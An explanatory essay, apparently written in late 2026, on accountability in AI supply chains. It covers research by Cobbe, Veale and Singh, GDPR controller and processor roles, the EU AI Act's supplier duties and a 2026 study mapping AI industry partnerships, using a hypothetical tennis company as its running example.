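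Suppose the tennis company's software cancels outdoor bookings whenever the weather service forecasts heavy rain, and a broken rain gauge causes a false forecast. Without shared records, the tennis company would know only that the forecast was wrong. Shared records would let it trace the cancellations back to the forecast and then to the gauge, and would let the weather service trace the bad reading forward to everyone who had acted on it. Software could also check the records as data arrived and ignore readings from an unreliable source.

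This was a proposal rather than a working system. It would need every organisation in the supply chain to keep records and share them, despite commercial reasons for secrecy.

### From online services to AI services

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Service*, Cobbe and Singh (2021) expected many applications to rely on AI services and thought this gave the providers significant power. They argued that under EU law a provider often shares responsibility with its customers for some of the personal data that passes through its service. They also argued that the law does not shield providers from liability when customers use a service illegally.

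In 2023 Cobbe and Singh wrote *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* with Michael Veale of University College London. In an algorithmic supply chain, several organisations contribute to producing, deploying and using an AI system.

The paper starts from the "many hands" problem, which is that it is hard to hold any one person responsible for an outcome when many people contributed to it. Helen Nissenbaum described this problem for computer systems in 1996. Cobbe, Veale and Singh thought that researchers had since learned to look at the whole organisation behind an AI system, but still paid too little attention to the other organisations it relied on.

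### Four features of algorithmic supply chains

Cobbe, Veale and Singh identified four features of these chains:

- Several organisations share the work of producing, deploying and using the AI, and each depends on the others.
- The organisations and the data flows between them keep changing.
- The major providers increasingly operate across many markets and control both the production and the distribution of AI.
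- The chains are consolidating around a few providers, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

The provider has more power because the dependence is unequal. A provider with a million customers would hardly notice if the tennis company left, but the tennis company might be unable to operate without the provider. Dependence also lets faults spread. If a facial recognition service works poorly on some groups of people, every app that uses it will too, and the app's developers may not find out until something goes wrong. Testing each component separately may not reveal the problem, because the testers may have used different criteria.

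Although a chain can take a different route each time it runs, the relationship between a developer and its main provider often lasts.

The largest providers own data centres, network infrastructure and the APIs that customers use to reach their models. They can also use customers' data to improve those models, so customers help produce the service they pay for. Even these companies often pay outside firms to clean and label training data, work that poorly paid people in the Global South commonly do. Smaller AI companies rent computing from the large providers, so a developer who avoids Amazon's AI services may still depend on Amazon's servers.

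### One provider at three points in a chain

A diagram in the 2023 paper shows that the same cloud provider can appear three times in one chain. An application developer sends data to a company that sells an AI service. The cloud provider supplies the infrastructure for that service, sells its own AI service to another cloud company in the chain, and runs the infrastructure for the developer's application.

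The tennis company could get into this position by adding an assistant that answers members' messages. It sends each message to an AI company, whose model runs on the hosting company's machines. The AI company passes messages in foreign languages to a translation company, which uses a translation model belonging to the hosting company. The hosting company still runs the tennis app too. If the tennis company moved its app to another host, its assistant would still depend on the old one for the machines that run the AI company's model and for the translation model.

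### The accountability horizon

The tennis company knows that it uses the AI company and may know where the AI company rents its computers, but it probably does not know whose model the translation company uses. Cobbe, Veale and Singh called this limit the accountability horizon, the point in a supply chain beyond which an actor cannot see who is involved or what they do.

This makes it hard to assess risks, because the risk of an AI system depends on both how the model works and what people use it for. Suppose the tennis company uses the same AI service to rank applicants for coaching jobs. The AI company knows how it trained and tested the model, but not that anyone is using it to choose tennis coaches. The tennis company can't inspect the model or its training data to find out whether it will mark down applicants with foreign qualifications. Neither company knows enough to assess the risk,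 and even if the tennis company tries, the AI company may update the model afterwards.

In *Out of Context* (2023), Lewicki, Lee and colleagues made a similar argument about fairness. What is fair depends on the context, so fairness is often incompatible with selling everyone the same service.

The problem is worst for general-purpose services. A company that sells only software for screening job applicants has a fairly good idea of how its customers use it. Cobbe, Veale and Singh suggested that providers of general services could question their customers, as banks do, and monitor their services for misuse. They noted that monitoring would reveal only another step or two of the chain.

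### Controllers, processors and power

Under the usual reading of the GDPR, the tennis company is the controller of its members' messages and has the main legal responsibility for them. The AI company is only its processor, which is a subordinate role. In practice, the AI company has more power, because it designed the model, decides when to change it and offers a standard contract that a small customer can only accept or refuse.

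Providers have an interest in remaining processors, because processors have fewer obligations than controllers. According to Cobbe, Veale and Singh, providers typically call themselves processors in their contracts even when they use customers' data to improve their own services. Developing AI models with that data may make them controllers, as Juliussen notes in *The AIaaS component* (2026).

A contract does not settle a company's role, because the CJEU has consistently held that what companies actually do matters more than what they have agreed to call themselves. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, took a similar position in *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*. But a provider's description of itself is tested only if someone sues or a regulator investigates. Making the companies joint controllers may not work either,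 since joint controllers must agree on how to divide their duties, and companies in a long chain may not know of each other.

There are good reasons to hold the customer responsible as well. The tennis company chose to use the AI, and its members may not know that anyone else is involved. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) think that the organisation using an AI system should keep the main responsibility, but that regulators should take account of the risks its suppliers create.

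### What the 2023 paper kept and changed

Cobbe, Veale and Singh cited the 2020 paper for four of their main points: data flows link the members of a chain, a few providers are important to many chains, the chains are consolidating, and companies can see only a step or two along a chain.

The 2020 research found only "some evidence of consolidation", so the market-share figures that the 2023 paper also cites are better evidence of it. The research supports the point about limited visibility more directly, because the Cambridge group ran into those limits itself, though as outsiders. The 2023 paper applies the same idea to companies inside the chain, which have contracts and invoices that outsiders lack. Those companies can still miss important things, as O2 missed the certificate in Ericsson's software.

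The biggest change was in the explanation of the problem. The 2020 paper put transparency first. In 2023, Cobbe, Veale and Singh still wanted companies to know more about their supply chains, but said that making the technology more transparent was not enough. They argued that providers arrange supply chains to increase their control while avoiding accountability.

In the 1990s, Nissenbaum noticed that software companies claimed strong property rights over their programs while denying responsibility for any harm they caused. Cobbe, Norval and Singh wrote that providers of online services still disclaim responsibility, but also keep control of the software after a customer starts using it, because they can change or withdraw it at any time. They added that providers can move parts of production, such as data labelling, to countries where labour is cheaper and privacy or employment law is weaker.

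It is hard to tell how far these arrangements are a deliberate attempt to avoid accountability, because they also save money. But if providers benefit from obscurity, they are unlikely to give it up voluntarily. The paper offers no concrete technical or organisational remedy. Its authors wanted to persuade other researchers to study supply chains. Microsoft, one of the three companies they singled out, helped fund the Cambridge group.

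### What the EU AI Act requires of suppliers

Cobbe, Veale and Singh criticised the draft of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Under the draft, a customer who used an AI service for a purpose its provider had not intended could become legally responsible for how the provider had trained and tested it. The customer could not meet the requirements for training and testing, while the provider would have no obligations. They feared that customers would pretend to comply.

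The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 with more duties for suppliers. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested their models and give information to companies that adapt them. These duties took effect in August 2025. Reed and colleagues point out that the information will be generic. For example, a developer has to document known biases in its training data, but does not have to work out how the risks would differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London.

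Article 25 of the Act deals more directly with the situation that worried the Cambridge authors. If a customer repurposes an AI system for a high-risk use, such as choosing between job applicants, the customer becomes legally responsible for the system. The original supplier must then cooperate and provide the necessary information and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses in advance.

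The tennis company could not rely on Article 25 yet, because an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026).

### Why information gets lost between suppliers

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why companies may not learn about all the risks in the AI they buy, even with a duty to share information. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, or may not realise that they have created a risk. Some risks also arise only when several suppliers' systems work together. A disclosure law could help with confidentiality, but not with risks that no supplier knows about.

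Companies may also prefer not to know about problems. If the tennis company monitors its assistant and finds one, it creates evidence that it knew and should have acted.

Customers can try to get information by requiring it in their contracts. British financial regulation requires firms that outsource important work to ensure that suppliers tell them about anything that could seriously affect the service. Reed and colleagues say this has encouraged suppliers to offer special terms to financial customers. The tennis company could hardly expect the same treatment, because banks are valuable customers and regulation obliges them to get this information.

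Better records might help, as the group had proposed in 2018, but people do not always keep them honestly. Cobbe, Norval and Singh all contributed to a study of this problem, *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who worked with or managed algorithmic systems. Its title refers to the way organisations reshape their work to produce the records that others demand, and to the side effects of doing so.

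Most of the organisations (87%) recorded information about their systems automatically, and 47% kept some records by hand. Of the 58 people who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 thought the changes were positive. But 23 of the 100 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people changing large amounts of information to meet performance targets and changing it back after the audit.

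This was a small survey of people recruited online, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry. It also covered records within organisations rather than records passed between them. Still, false records would be a serious problem for decision provenance. If the weather service altered its records to hide the broken rain gauge, the tennis company's own records might not reveal what had gone wrong, even if they were perfect.

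### Mapping the AI supply chain

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used public documents to find out who supplies whom. They started with 36 major model providers and searched Google for news of each one's partnerships, investments and other deals, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract the relationships described in more than 13,000 documents. After merging duplicate names and removing organisations that rarely appeared, they had a network of 4,520 organisations with 37,472 links.

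They checked 50 randomly chosen relationships by hand. Forty-five were correct in every detail they checked, and one was wrong about whether a deal was complete or only proposed. They could not check the other four, for example because the page no longer existed.

Google had the most links (1,345), followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon came sixth with 522. This partly fits the 2023 paper's emphasis on Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but it also shows the importance of Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and of model developers. But all six were among the companies the researchers started with, so the search was bound to find many of their deals.

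Cen and colleagues also calculated the index of concentration that competition authorities use. Among companies, the score was 0.020 overall, 0.036 for AI models and 0.054 for chips and computing. The scores are based on shares of reported relationships, not sales, so a huge contract can count for no more than a small one. They would be very low for a market, but the researchers thought scores based on revenue would probably be higher.

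A better sign of inequality is that the best-connected tenth of companies accounted for 80% of the strength of the network's links. This share and another measure of inequality had both tended to increase, so Cen and colleagues concluded that concentration was rising. But the number of equally sized companies that would produce the same index score had also tended to increase, which is a sign of falling concentration. Many new companies with only a deal or two each could raise the top tenth's share even if the biggest companies' own shares did not grow.

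The data also show how quickly details of the supply chain go out of date. Cobbe, Veale and Singh wrote in 2023 that OpenAI ran exclusively on Microsoft's Azure cloud and that customers could reach its commercial services only through Azure. The documents Cen and colleagues collected describe OpenAI as also offering its models through Google Cloud, and one from April 2026 calls its partnership with Microsoft "transactional, not exclusive". But the companies remain close. Cen and colleagues found links between them in all 48 months, and by October 2025 OpenAI had committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services.

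Money can also flow around the chain in a circle, which makes it hard to say which company is upstream of which. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 helped found MGX, an investment firm that put money into OpenAI, which buys computing from Microsoft.

Cen and colleagues could find relationships far upstream because, unlike the Cambridge group, they did not need to follow data from a user's device. But they could find only relationships described in public documents, mostly in English, and about 80% of the links were each based on a single document. They would probably miss the tennis company's assistant, because a small company that starts paying for an AI service does not usually make the news.
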